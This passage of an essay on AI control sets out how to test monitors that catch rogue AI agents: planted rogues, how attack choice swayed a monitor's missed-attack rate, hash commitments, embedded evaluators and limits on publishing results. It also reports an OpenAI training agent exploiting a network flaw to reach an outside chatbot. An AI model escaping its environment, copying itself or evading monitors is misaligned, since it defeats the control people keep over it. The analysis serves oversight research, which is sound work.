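Testers can remove the reward for waiting to stop a rogue by counting all its copies as one case and deducting points for harm done before the stop. To discourage an enforcer from creating rogues to stop, they can give credit only for the agents they planted. But an enforcer that could recognise planted agents would then gain nothing from stopping real rogues, so the provider should also investigate where other rogues came from and give credit for stopping those the enforcer did not help create.

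A company that tests its own enforcer benefits if the planted agents are easy to catch. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) shows how much such a company could sway the result through its choice of attacks. The institute's red team tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production, and varied only how it generated synthetic attacks. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks. When the team trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, the miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on the amount of training. The highest miss rate was 6.4% with optimised prompts and 23.0% with edited transcripts.

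The red team had developed every attack against other monitors, so the 23% miss rate didn't come from tailoring attacks to this one. The company could have published either 0.2% or 23% without falsifying anything. The highest figure may overstate the miss rate in real use, because real rogues may be less skilful than the best attacker. Davies says evaluators need a separate argument for why their attacks are informative about real use, and that making a convincing one is an open problem.

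The provider could pay a red team for every plant that the enforcer misses. That would reward hard plants, but also impossible ones that leave no evidence. A third party would have to check each missed plant and discard those that no competent investigator could have caught.

### Who should hold the list of plants?

The full list should go to somebody outside the company that built the enforcer, because developers who can see it may train on it or explain away bad results. The people who review shutdowns shouldn't have it either, or they might excuse a wrongful action as a mistake in a test. But if a replicator starts to spread at night, someone on duty has to be able to find out whose it is. One arrangement would be:

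| Who | What they may know |
|---|---|
| The enforcer, its developers and the staff who review its decisions | That tests happen |
| A duty officer | Whether one particular agent is a plant, with a record of every question |
| The outside evaluator | The whole list |

The evaluator could also change a label after seeing the results. To rule this out, it can publish a *hash* of the list before the test. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes completely if anybody edits the file. The evaluator adds random characters to the list before computing the hash, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. After the test, the evaluator shows the list to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and confirms that it matches the published one.

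### Evaluators inside AI companies

Evaluators need access to a system to plant convincing cases in it. Apollo Research has proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company and try to confirm or refute its safety claims. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model come too late, because the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development.

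monika_j and Hobbhahn applied the idea to monitors in November 2026. They propose six claims for evaluators to test. As well as the claims about coverage and detection, these include a claim that the monitors themselves are trusted. Planted cases could test all three for an enforcer. Testers would put plants in every part of the data centre to check coverage, use rogues of many kinds to check detection, and include rogues built on the enforcer's own model as a partial check of trust. The proposal leaves out sandboxes and blocking, since it asks whether anyone would notice a misbehaving agent and disclose the incident properly. An enforcer could satisfy all of that and still be bad at stopping rogues.

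OpenAI has agreed to a first trial, in which a team of six from Apollo will work there for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

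Mowshowitz welcomes the agreement but says it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. It also falls short of the recommendation in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* for continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Four months may be long enough to test one version of a monitor, but Apollo expects to repeat its monitor tests when companies release new versions. Apollo also sells its own monitor, Watcher, so it may sometimes test competing products.

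### What outside reviewers can publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic illustrate a tension between how much outside reviewers can see and how much they can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the report's public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

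Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists, among its limitations, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence, so readers know where they have to take METR's word.

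The details that would let readers judge the planted agents would also help rogues evade the enforcer. Testers could publish the counts for each broad type of plant and show the plants themselves to a second evaluator. Publishing retired plants would let more people scrutinize them, but future models might learn from them what tests look like.

### AI attackers that never stop testing

OpenAI runs a different kind of test continuously. According to 日本時事新聞, teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from the sealed environment where it trains new models, or to break through the environment's boundaries. The attackers get stronger whenever the company's models do, so the test doesn't depend on a fixed set of plants. A cloud provider could similarly have AI agents invent new rogues every day to test its enforcer. But agents that run on the same model as the enforcer may share its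 blind spots, and any weakness they don't report stays open. OpenAI also runs its own tests, so outsiders depend on its account of the results.

Tests with planted rogue agents should time the whole response, from detection to shutdown. In a real escape in September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In that time, a rogue agent that doubled every ten minutes could have made more than 32,000 copies. A test that scored only detection would have rated this response highly despite the delay. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and its central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

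### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The deadline is part of a non-binding accord with the White House (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

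The companies will hire their auditors before they have agreed on the standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. An auditor could use the time before then to ask for tests of the companies' monitors, using a list of planted agents that the companies don't have. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose one that won't ask for these tests.
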